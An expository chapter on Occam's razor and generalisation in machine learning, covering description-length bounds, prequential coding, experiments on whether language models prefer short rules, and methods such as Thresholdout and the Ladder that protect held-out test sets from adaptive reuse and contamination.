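By the earlier formula for random test items, a rule that fails on a share *e* of the source fits *m* independent examples with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is at most exp(−em). But a learner chooses its rule after seeing the examples, so we have to allow for every rule it could have chosen. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) therefore adds up the probabilities. If there are N possible rules, the chance that at least one rule with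 an error rate above *e* fits all the examples is at most N(1 − e)ᵐ.

There are at most 2ᴸ rules of exactly L bits. A slightly more careful version gives each rule of L bits a share δ × 2⁻ᴸ of the total risk δ that the bound is wrong. These shares add up to no more than δ as long as no complete rule is the beginning of another. Setting exp(−em) equal to the rule's share and solving for *e* gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of L bits that fits all *m* examples has an error rate of at most

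(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For the 12-bit version of "largest number", 100 examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is (8.3 + 3.0)/100, or about 11%. The 3.0 also appears in the earlier limit for a held-out test of 100 items. The 8.3 is added because the same examples were used to choose the rule. Each extra bit in the rule's description raises the limit by about 0.7 percentage points.

| Rule | Length | Limit after 3 examples | Limit after 100 examples |
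|---|---|---|---|
| "Last number" | 4 bits | None | 5.8% |
| "Largest number", three symbols | 12 bits | None | 11.3% |
| Lookup table, 16 bits per example | 48 or 1,600 bits | None | None |

"None" means the formula gives more than 100%. The table of stored answers never gets a useful limit because it grows as fast as the number of examples.

A held-out test doesn't need a description language, but it uses up examples. With 200 examples, a teacher could show the learner 100 and hold back the other 100. If the learner got all the held-out examples right, the error limit would be 3.0%. If the learner instead used all 200, the Occam bound would be 2.9% for a 4-bit rule and 5.7% for a 12-bit one. Holding examples back gives the better limit here for all but the shortest rules.

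Like the limit from a held-out test, the bound applies only to cases from the same source as the examples. If all 100 examples are ascending lists, the wrong rule gets a tighter limit (5.8%) than the correct rule (11.3%), but neither limit applies to shuffled lists.

Two other conditions are easy to break. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes explicit that the weight given to each rule must not depend on the examples. If a teacher sees the answers and then invents a one-symbol word for the rule that fits them, the rule becomes short but the bound is not valid. The formula also requires the rule to fit every example. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version that allows mistakes by adding a margin to the observed error rate. With 100 examples and 4,096 possible rules (the number that 12 bits can distinguish), the margin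 is about 24 percentage points.

### Scoring each example before the learner sees it

The two-part code needs an explicit description of the rule, which is hard to write for a neural network with millions of weights. *Prequential coding* avoids this. The name combines "predictive" and "sequential", and the method tests the learner on each example before the learner uses it:

1. The learner assigns a probability to each possible answer to the next example, using only the earlier examples.
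2. The tester reveals the right answer and charges −log₂ p bits, where *p* is the probability the learner gave it. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs 1 bit and 1/16 costs 4 bits.
3. The learner updates itself on that example and moves to the next.
4. The tester adds up the charges.

Suppose a learner starts with three equally likely rules: "first number", "last number" and "largest number". It gives each answer a probability equal to the share of the remaining rules that predict that answer.

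| List | Right answer | Probability the learner gave it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 4, 7] | 7 | 2/3 | 0.585 bits |
| [2, 5] | 5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| [3, 8, 9] | 9 | 1 | 0 bits |
| [9, 2, 6] | 9 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The total is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, which is the number of bits needed to name one rule out of three. These bits come from the learner's early uncertainty, since it never receives a description of the rule. This is how a prequential code includes the complexity of what the learner has learned. A learner that only memorised answers and guessed evenly among 16 symbols for each new list would need 4 bits every time.

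Each example in this procedure is held out until the learner predicts it. Grünwald compares the method with cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly holds out a different part of the data and trains on the rest. In prequential coding, the learner predicts each example exactly once and never uses later examples to predict earlier ones. A low total therefore means the learner predicted unseen answers well from the start or soon learned to.

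Like a random split, this method can't distinguish between two rules unless the data include an example on which they disagree. Without [9, 2, 6], the total in the table would stay at 0.585 bits however many ascending lists followed, because "last number" and "largest number" give the same answer on every ascending list. When a diagnostic item does appear, the number of bits it adds depends on how confident the learner was in the wrong rule. If a learner gave "last number" a probability of 90% and "largest number" 10%, [9, 2, 6] would add 3.3 bits. If the learner were certain of "last number", the total would become infinite, so practical versions give every answer at least a small probability.

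The total also leaves out the learner. A learner that started with "largest number" as its only rule would have a total of zero for all four lists, because someone had already built in the answer. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, say that a complete description of the data must therefore include the learning method. They address this by training one learner on many different tasks, so that it can't succeed by storing the answer to one of them.

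Elmoznino and colleagues' main result links prequential coding to how language models learn. A model trained to predict the next item in a sequence minimises the sum of −log p over the items, which is the prequential code length. If the sequence consists of solved examples, training rewards the model for working out each new task from as few examples as possible. They argue that this favours simple rules, since a learner can usually work out a simple rule from fewer examples than a complicated one.

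Yang and colleagues use the prequential code to estimate how complex a trained network is. From its length, they subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same answers with the final network, which has seen them all, and call the difference the *regret*. In the list example, the final learner predicts every answer with certainty, so the regret is the full 1.585 bits. They prove that, under some conditions on the training, a small expected regret limits how much worse a network can do on test items than on training items. Like the Occam bound, their proof assumes that chance alone decides which items go into training and which into the test.

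### Is a shorter rule more likely to be true?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what these results justify. The most ambitious view, built into Solomonoff's method, is that a shorter description makes a rule more probable before any data arrives. The list example shows how much this depends on the language. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, an 8-bit difference gives odds of 2⁸, or 256 to 1. A learner would favour "last number" by those odds in the language without a word for "largest", and the rival rule by the same odds in the language that builds "last" from three symbols.

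The Occam bound doesn't support the ambitious view. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) traces a long argument about this. In 1987, Blumer and colleagues presented a result of this kind as showing that Occam's razor leads to rules that predict well. But Judea Pearl had already pointed out in 1978 that such results depend on the number of rules under consideration, and that the rules' simplicity is incidental. Short rules do well in the proof only because there can't be many of them. If a teacher chose 4,096 long and convoluted rules before seeing any data and numbered them from 1 to 4,096, each would have a 12-bit description and get the same 11% limit as "largest number".

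Grünwald defends the preference for simplicity as a strategy for small samples, not as a claim that simple rules are more often true. A strategy, he says, can be clever or stupid but not true or false. In his example, the true relationship is the exponential function eˣ, which no polynomial matches exactly. With few noisy points, MDL selects a polynomial of low degree, because the data can't yet determine a more complicated one. This polynomial is false but predicts better than a more complicated one would. As more points arrive, MDL selects higher degrees and the curve gets closer to eˣ.

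Grünwald also rejects the charge that description lengths are arbitrary. Later versions of MDL measure the complexity of a whole family of rules, such as all straight lines, by how many different patterns of data it can fit. That number stays the same however one writes the formulas. But this measure can't decide between "last number" and "largest number". Each is a single rule that fits one pattern of answers, so each has a complexity of zero. The teacher would then have to add a code for naming the rule. Grünwald recommends treating all the candidates equally where possible, which avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves the two rules tied.

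Sterkenburg takes a middle position. He agrees that the theory gives no reason to prefer a simple rule over a complicated one, but argues that it does give a reason to prefer a simple *class* of rules. He measures a class by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a rule matching every possible pattern of yes and no answers. This can differ from the length of the formula. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because, for any n, they can produce every pattern on some set of n points.

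The lower a class's VC dimension, the stronger the guarantee that the rule that best fits the examples will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. The guarantee doesn't extend to rules outside the class. If the teacher limits the learner to "first number" and "last number", the learner needs few examples to find the better one, but neither is the intended rule. A larger class may contain the right rule but needs more data. Sterkenburg holds that users have to choose how large a class to use based on what they already know about the problem.

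Grünwald admits that MDL sometimes fails to find the best candidate rule when none of them describes the source well, even though it was designed not to need a true rule among the candidates. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* studies this failure and gives a method that does approach the best available candidate. The method chooses the rule with the smallest sum of its observed error rate and a penalty based on the Occam bound.

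Another reason to prefer simpler models is convenience. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a version of the razor that applies only after two models have proved equally good on new cases. The simpler one may then be preferable because it is easier to understand or takes less computation to run. This version doesn't assume that simpler models are more likely to be true, but it can't help a teacher who has only ascending lists predict what the learner will do with [9, 2, 6].

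## Whether shorter rules do better on held-out cases

The Occam bound limits how often a short rule can fail, but it doesn't show that a longer rule fitting the same examples would fail more often. A researcher can test this by collecting several rules that fit the same visible examples, measuring their lengths and trying them on new cases.

### Short and long formulas on new worlds

In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) compared shorter and longer formulas written by language models on held-out cases. Each problem shows a model several small "worlds", each with up to twelve objects. An object can have property P, property Q, both or neither, and two kinds of arrow, R and S, connect the objects. Some objects are labelled, and the model has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. For example, the formula might pick out every object whose R arrows all lead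 to objects that have an S arrow to something with property P.

The labels come from a planted formula, which serves as the intended rule. A program checks the model's formula on every object, so nobody has to judge whether it fits.

The length of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, which is roughly the number of symbols in it. Its *excess length* is its length minus that of the planted formula. Batzoglou calls a formula near-gold if its excess length is at most 1 and bloated if it is more than 25.

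The main version has 375 problems. When a model's formula fitted all the visible worlds, Batzoglou tested it on five new worlds from the same generator. A new world counted as a success only if the formula was right about every object in it.

| Model | New worlds right, near-gold formulas | New worlds right, longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.6% | 30.4% |
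| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | 73.3% |

The shorter formulas did better for every model. The small gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro means little, because only about three of its fitting formulas were in the longer group.

The table could exaggerate the benefit of brevity for two reasons. The near-gold group includes exact copies of the planted formula, which can't fail, and models may write long formulas mainly for hard problems. Batzoglou therefore compared different models' formulas for the same problem and left out exact copies. Compact formulas were right on 86.9% of the new worlds and bloated ones on 12.5%. The compact formula did better in 92% of the problems and worse in 3%. Some of the compact formulas may still have been reworded versions of the planted formula, but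 that would be a good reason for a tester to prefer them.

Many of the bloated formulas were patchworks, which divide the objects into cases and give each case its own condition. Suppose the teacher adds [9, 2, 6] → 9 to the three ascending lists. A learner could patch "return the last number" by adding "but if the list starts with 9, return the first". The patched rule fits all four examples but gives 4 for [8, 3, 4], where the right answer is 8. GPT-5.2 found a fitting formula for 43.7% of the problems, and more than half of those formulas were bloated.

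The design of the problems also favoured short formulas. The generator rejected any problem that could be solved by a single property or arrow, by a piece of the planted formula, or by a formula without "every" or "some". It also kept a list of about 1,500 wrong formulas, many of them short, and accepted a new world only if it ruled out at least one that still fitted. As a result, few formulas shorter than the planted one fitted every example. GPT-5.4, for instance, found one in only 3.2% of the problems. The experiment therefore shows that short formulas do better after the designer has removed most of the short wrong ones.

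### Networks that start with the right rule

A related experiment in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) started with neural networks that already had the right rule and tested whether they kept it during training. The networks predicted the next symbol in strings from six small artificial languages. In one language, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Others have correctly matched brackets, nested sums, or simple English sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

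For each language, the researchers had a network that gave every possible next symbol its true probability. They then searched for networks that scored better on a set of training strings. The score added a penalty to the network's prediction error, and the researchers compared four choices:

- *L1*, the sum of the sizes of the network's weights
- *L2*, the sum of their squares
- description length, the number of bits needed to write down the whole network
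- no penalty, but a limit on the network's size

L1 and L2 regularization are standard ways to discourage overfitting. They penalize large weights, but a small weight can also take many bits to write down. The description-length code stores each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) gets a shorter code than the smaller weight 0.02234 (1117/50,000). A network can use the extra digits in weights like 0.02234 to store details of the training strings.

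A genetic algorithm made random changes to the networks and kept those with better scores. The next table shows how far the final networks fell short of the best possible score on test strings in four of the languages. An asterisk marks a network that gave a correct next symbol a probability of zero.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2%* | 11.4%* | 13.0%* |
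| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5%* | 10.7%* | 15.1%* |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1%* | 21.3%* | 12.5%* |
| Simple English | 2.0%* | 12.6%* | 21.0%* | 39.4%* |

The asterisks matter because a network can have a good percentage and still fail completely on rare strings. A network that gives a correct symbol zero probability has an infinite prediction error, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with a tiny probability to get a finite score. The L1 network in the first row is only 0.2% from the best score, yet it gives some correct strings zero probability.

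With the other penalties, the search usually found networks that predicted the training strings better than the true rule did but the test strings worse, because they had fit chance patterns in the training sample. The description-length penalty largely prevented this, because storing a chance pattern took more bits than it saved.

Even under the penalty that did best overall, the search sometimes turned a perfect network into an imperfect one. For two kinds of bracket, it shortened the network from 579 bits to 327. Predicting the training strings then took only about 9 bits more, so the total was much lower, but the shorter network did 2% worse on the test strings. For simple English, the search cut the network from 870 bits to 414. The shorter network predicted the training sentences slightly better than the original, but it gave zero probability to a correct word in the test.

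When the researchers fixed the networks' structure and let the search change only the weights, description length again did best overall. On the two counting languages, however, all four choices ended within 0.2% of the best possible score.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a search could find the right networks from scratch. The starting network for one kind of bracket came from a search with the description-length penalty, so it is unsurprising that the same penalty preserved it. Developers also train most networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and can't use this penalty because the number of bits changes in jumps. Abudy and colleagues tried gradient descent with L1, L2 and no penalty on three languages. All the networks got worse, but those without a penalty moved only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points further from the best score. The researchers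 tested L1 and L2 at only one strength in these runs, and weaker penalties might have done less harm.

### Whether language models prefer simple rules

If shorter rules often do better, it matters whether language models tend to choose them. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues studied this in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) using *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. The next symbol depends on the last one in an order-1 chain and on the last three in an order-3 chain. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference, so an order-3 rule can always explain an order-1 sequence.

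With four symbols, an order-1 chain has four sets of probabilities to estimate, one for each possible last symbol, while an order-3 chain has 64. Estimating 64 sets from the same short sequence gives rougher predictions.

Deora and colleagues trained a small Transformer on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains and then gave it new sequences. Its predictions matched a count of which symbols had followed the current one for order-1 sequences, and a count of which had followed the last three symbols for order-3 sequences. The model had learned to use the simpler kind of rule when it was enough. The researchers report the same preference in a version with linear regression.

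They explain the result with Bayesian probability. A small example with lists shows how this works. Suppose a teacher tosses a coin. After heads, the teacher picks one of four simple rules: "first", "last", "smallest" or "largest". After tails, the teacher picks one of these rules for lists with fewer than three numbers and, separately, one for longer lists. The two picks can be the same, so every rule possible after heads is also possible after tails.

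The learner then sees the three original examples. Two of the four simple rules, "last" and "largest", fit them, so a simple rule has a 1/2 chance of fitting. A two-case rule has to be right for both the short list and the long ones, so its chance is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The examples therefore favour the simple group by 2 to 1. If the complicated rules had five cases, and the examples were ascending lists that covered all five, the odds would be 16 to 1.

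The calculation counts against rules with many cases because each case has to fit by luck. It can't separate "last" from "largest" because both rules are simple.

The preference also suited the Transformer's training data, because half the sequences came from order-1 chains and a simple explanation was often correct. Deora and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4, which they had not trained. They gave it strings of bits with answers that fitted two rules, copying the first bit and taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit. This shows that it preferred that rule, but the examples did not determine which rule was correct.

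### Why models still miss the simplest explanation

A different kind of test gives a less favourable result. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models a family tree of invented categories with some facts missing, and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. To illustrate with real animals, suppose Amy, Sally and Polly are cats and all three are cute. The single hypothesis "all cats are cute" explains all three observations. A model could also repeat the observations as three hypotheses, which would explain them but not predict whether a fourth cat is cute.

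The study scores an answer in three ways. *Weak accuracy* requires that the hypotheses explain every observation. *Strong accuracy* requires that they match the missing facts exactly. *Quality* is the average number of times each hypothesis is needed to explain the observations, divided by the same average for the missing facts.

In one example, three missing facts explain three observations each, for an average of 3. One of these facts is that all rodents are mammals. A model that instead proposes "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adds an unnecessary claim about cats, has five hypotheses. They are used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for an average of 2, so the quality is 2/3. The answer explains all the observations, but it can't be used to work out whether a hamster is a mammal.

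When the tree had one level and one fact was missing, all the models in the main comparison were more than 80% accurate by both measures. When several facts were missing, most of them fell below 50% once the tree had a second level. The stronger models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better. On small trees they nearly always explained the observations but matched the missing facts noticeably less often, and the difference remained on larger trees. Common mistakes included repeating an observation, reversing a relation ("all mammals are cats") and ignoring a category that would have covered several cases at once.

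Solved examples helped somewhat, especially when their trees were as large as the one in the test. Further training on such problems raised the strong accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11 percentage points on the smallest trees but only 1.5 on the largest.

Brevity does not determine how far to generalise, either. "All felines are cute" would explain the same three cats with one hypothesis, so the study's formula would give it the same quality score as "all cats are cute". Only strong accuracy distinguishes the two, because it compares the answer with the fact the researchers removed.

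In *InductionBench*, Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) showed models strings before and after a hidden transformation and asked for a minimal set of rules that would produce the changes. Even the leading models of the time struggled with the simplest class of transformations. If a model can't find any rule that fits, its results don't show whether it would prefer a short one.

These results are compatible with those of Deora and colleagues because the tasks differed. The Transformer had been trained on both kinds of chain and only had to predict the next symbol. GPT-4 had to continue a pattern that fit a very simple rule. In the other two tests, the model had to find an unfamiliar set of rules among many possibilities and write it down. A model can be biased toward simple rules but fail to find them and produce a list of special cases instead.

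The formulas in Batzoglou's study fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 solved every problem in the easiest group, but only 21% in a harder group with more worlds and more complicated planted formulas. Across all problems, fewer than half of its fitting formulas came within 25 nodes of the planted one. The explanation is not certain, because Batzoglou did not systematically test whether asking for shorter formulas would produce them.

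### Compression as a way to solve puzzles

A solver can also search for a short description directly, as Ferré's program did for grid puzzles. A later example is CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. For each puzzle, it trains a new small network of about 76,000 parameters on that puzzle's grids alone. During training, it searches for a short combined description of the network's settings and any corrections needed to reproduce the known grids. The network also generates the missing output grid as its answer.

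CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Large language models have scored much higher. GPT-5.2 solved about 80% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the runs by Beger and colleagues, and newer models have done better. Land's solver, which combined several language models, scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

But those models had learned from enormous amounts of other material, while CompressARC learned only from the puzzle it was solving. Its 20% score is evidence that a short description of a few grids can predict a new one. Liao and Gu also designed the network to treat colours alike and to handle rotated and reflected grids in the same way. These choices suit the puzzles, so the score isn't due to description length alone.

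### When the wrong rule is the shorter one

A preference for simple rules causes errors when the simplest rule that fits is wrong. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each of their images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. A network could therefore classify the images correctly from either half alone.

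The digits are much easier to tell apart, and the networks relied on them almost entirely. Accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the images, but hardly changed when they shuffled the vehicles. A random split would have missed the problem because its images would have had the same pairings of digits and vehicles. Combining several networks did not reliably help, since they could all rely on the digits.

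Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in a more natural setting, bird photographs, where networks used the background instead of the bird. Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech to children, and the networks moved the first auxiliary verb more often than the main one. In each case the wrong rule was simple and general, and nothing in its form showed that it was wrong.

A more recent example comes from the second version of the task in Batzoglou's study, which has 200 problems. The model sees seven or eight "yes" worlds and two or three "no" worlds. Its formula must pick out exactly the labelled objects in every "yes" world, and must not do so in any "no" world. For the list rule, a "no" example might be [9, 2, 6] → 6, which would rule out "last number" because that rule gives 6.

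Models solved this version more often. GPT-5.4 found an acceptable formula for 79.0% of the problems, compared with 43.5% in the main version. But its near-gold formulas were right on only 12.1% of new "yes" worlds, compared with 92.6% in the main version. Across the ten models in this comparison, near-gold formulas were right on 7.2% to 16.7% of these worlds, and longer formulas on 1.4% to 9.3%. Brevity still helped a little, but most of the short formulas were wrong too.

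The way Batzoglou built the problems probably explains much of the difference. Batzoglou designed the generator so that two to four known wrong formulas fit all the "yes" worlds, and the "no" worlds then rule out some of them. A formula passes a "no" world if it gets even one object wrong there, and most wrong formulas do, so a short wrong formula that was not among those known ones could pass easily. Batzoglou also points out that these "yes" worlds can be easier to fit with simple formulas than those in the main version.

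Missing information also allows more short alternatives to the planted formula. In a third version of the task, some of the arrows are hidden, and a formula is acceptable if it fits under at least one way of filling them in. GPT-5.4 found an acceptable formula shorter than the planted one in 24.5% of these problems, compared with 3.2% in the main version. An automatic search found an acceptable formula for every problem in this version but for fewer than half in the main one.

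Length is therefore a useful guide when the wrong rules that fit are patchworks and the intended rule is short, but not when a wrong rule is as short as the intended one or shorter. Before relying on length, a developer can list the short rules in the language and check which ones fit the visible examples, as in the search behind Batzoglou's main version. If two fit, the developer needs an example on which they disagree.

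Each list that contradicts the shortcut "last number" adds an exception to its description, while the right rule, "largest number", stays the same length. As the earlier count of bits showed, a single contradiction may not be enough to make the right rule shorter than the shortcut.

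## What repeated use and leaks do to a held-out set

A hidden example that contradicts a shortcut stops being useful as a test once the developer has used it to choose the rule. Suppose the teacher hides the lists [5, 9, 2], [4, 7, 8, 2] and [3, 12, 9] and tells the developer only how many of them each rule gets right. "Last number" and "the larger of the two ends" both get none right. The developer keeps trying rules that fit the visible examples and arrives at "the larger of the last two numbers", a rival rule from earlier that gets all three right but is still wrong. Because the developer used the scores to choose the rule, the hidden lists served as three more visible examples, even though the developer never saw them.

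Researchers call repeated use of a held-out set *adaptive reuse* when the developer chooses each new rule in response to earlier scores on that set. In many competitions the test inputs are public and only the answers are secret. A developer could change one submitted answer at a time, see whether the score rises, and gradually build a lookup table of the whole answer key.

### How much a score reveals

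The earlier limit of about 3/n applied to a perfect score on a test used once. A more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, covers any score. Take one rule, fixed before anyone draws the test items. The chance that its score on *n* independent items differs from its accuracy on the whole source by more than *e* is at most

2 exp(−2ne²)

For 1,000 items and e = 0.05, or five percentage points, this is 1.3%.

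Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to extend such bounds to a developer who has already received feedback from the same items:

1. Feedback of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ different forms, so a developer with a fixed way of responding to it can end up with at most 2ᴮ different rules.
2. Each of these rules, taken alone, obeys the bound for a fixed rule.
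3. The chance that the developer's final rule has a misleading score is therefore at most the sum of the separate chances, 2ᴮ × 2 exp(−2ne²).

This calculation adds up chances as the Occam bound does, but the number of rules depends on the length of the feedback rather than the length of the rules' descriptions. The rules can therefore be any length.

With e = 0.05 and 10 bits of feedback, the multiplier is 1,024. For 1,000 items the formula gives 13.8, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For 5,000 items it gives about 3 in 100 million.

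| Feedback received | Bound with 1,000 items | Bound with 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 3 in 100 billion |
| 10 bits | No guarantee | 3 in 100 million |
| 30 bits | No guarantee | 3% |
| 40 bits | No guarantee | No guarantee |

One exact score on 1,000 items carries about ten bits of information, since there are 1,001 possible scores. An exact score on 5,000 items carries about 12.3 bits, while a pass-or-fail answer gives at most one. With 5,000 items, a developer could therefore receive 30 pass-or-fail answers but only two exact scores before the bound rose above 5%. Each further bit requires about 139 more items to keep the same guarantee.

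These figures allow for a developer who uses the feedback in the most harmful way possible. When the bound exceeds 1, the score may still be accurate, but the formula can't guarantee that it is.

A tester can also reveal fewer bits about the held-out set by stopping after a set number of failures. If a tester answers up to 100 pass-or-fail questions but stops after the second failure, there are only 5,051 possible records of the answers, so they reveal about 12 bits at most instead of 100. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in their SparseValidate method, which suits a developer whose rules usually pass.

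### A held-out set that rarely shows its scores

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, gives the developer a score for each rule while revealing little about the hidden items. The tester first chooses a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget for the number of times the algorithm may give out a held-out score. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold and then handles each rule as follows:

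1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the rule's score on the training data and on the held-out set.
3. It compares the gap between the two with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise for each comparison.
4. If the gap is no larger than the threshold, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, takes one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

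If a developer trains on ascending lists and the held-out set contains shuffled ones, the rule "largest number" scores 100% on both, so it uses none of the budget. The rule "last number" scores far lower on the shuffled lists than on the ascending ones, so it uses one unit.

The noise stops the developer from detecting the effect of any single hidden item. Dwork and colleagues took this technique from *differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one person.

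They demonstrated the problem with artificial data that contained nothing to learn. Each of 20,000 cases consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by chance, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases. An imaginary analyst put half the cases in a training set and half in a held-out set, then built a classifier:

1. The analyst measured how strongly each of the 10,000 variables correlated with the label in each half.
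2. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both.
3. The analyst took the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on each label.

The classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set. By chance, about 5% of the variables, or roughly 500, should pass the second step. Each matches the held-out labels only slightly better than chance, but the vote adds these small advantages together. The analyst's mistake was using the held-out set both to choose the variables and to score the result. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because the same data would still have served both purposes.

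When the analyst used the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. The algorithm returned the training score whenever it was within four points of the held-out score, so the reported accuracy could still be off by that much. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

In theory, the number of rules Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit. But under the main theorem, the guarantee for 1,000 rules, with a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, requires about seven million held-out items even with a budget of one overfitting rule. The experiment used 10,000 items and looser settings than the proof allows, so it shows that the method can work without the guarantee, but only on one artificial problem.

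### Leaderboards that report only clear improvements

Competition leaderboards reuse a held-out set in public. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, ranks teams on one part of the hidden answers during a competition and on another part at the end. It also rounds the scores and limits how often teams can submit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the live ranking that rounding does little to prevent:

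1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these advantages. The attacker's lead over chance grows with √(k/n) for *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions against 4,000 answers would produce a list that scores about 57%, but the same method would be right only half the time on any other items. Blum and Hardt's proof still holds when a leaderboard rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 answers.

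Their alternative, the Ladder, records each team's best score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it republishes the old one. With a step of one point, a team's score can improve only about 100 times however often it submits, so the team learns from most submissions only that they were not clear improvements.

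Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and a held-out set of n examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The bound depends on the logarithm of k, so doubling the number of submissions changes it little. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and a team never learns how good its weaker submissions were. It also assumes that teams do not open several accounts, unless the organiser runs a separate Ladder for each rank.

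An organiser may not know what step to choose, so a second version sets the step to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far, measured on the same items. This makes small improvements easier to detect, because good submissions tend to fail on the same items. Blum and Hardt attacked this version with random answers, this time keeping every list that raised the best score. The Ladder's reported score stayed close to the true score, while the score under Kaggle's method became steadily more misleading.

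They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition about photo quality. The only change in the top ten of the final ranking was that sixth and eighth place swapped. The original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm in such a competition, but not how much it would help in one with heavy overfitting.

Reuse sometimes does less damage than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because some developers look at the hidden score only to see whether a new version clearly beats the previous best, and so already follow the Ladder's method.

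### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, the collection of grid puzzles that Land's solver attempted, separates its tasks by who may see them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* describes four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Who may have seen them | Use | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Anyone | Training systems | Nothing, since these are visible examples |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests | Judging a system on its training tasks, if developers keep the sets apart |
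| Semi-private | 120 | The organisers and a few outside companies | Live leaderboards | Answers that a model could copy from the internet |
| Private | 120 | The organisers only | Final competition ranking | Leaks through outside companies, and tuning to the live leaderboard |

Testing a commercial model on the semi-private set means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, which creates some risk of a leak. The private set also protects against adaptive reuse. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition. The feedback they received during the competition came from the semi-private set, so they could not use it to tune their systems to the private tasks. The winner scored 24.03% on the private set.

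ARC Prize made the three evaluation sets similar in difficulty and expects a system's scores on them to differ by less than one point if it has not overfitted. A much higher score on the public set would be a warning sign, but with only 120 tasks per set, large gaps can also arise by chance. If the tasks were random draws and a system solved about 60% of them, its scores on two sets would have to differ by roughly 12 points before the tester could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Even on a set's first use, Hoeffding's inequality cannot guarantee that a score on 120 tasks is within five points of the system's true success rate.

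A partial leak could easily stay within that margin. *Contamination* means that test items or their answers have entered a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. A comparison of two sets of 120 would usually fail to detect this eight-point error.

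### Training on similar puzzles

Chollet and colleagues argue that a private set can also fail without any leak. If the public and private tasks are very similar, a model trained on a lot of public material can learn what these puzzles are usually like. They call this knowledge overfitting and say it is now happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

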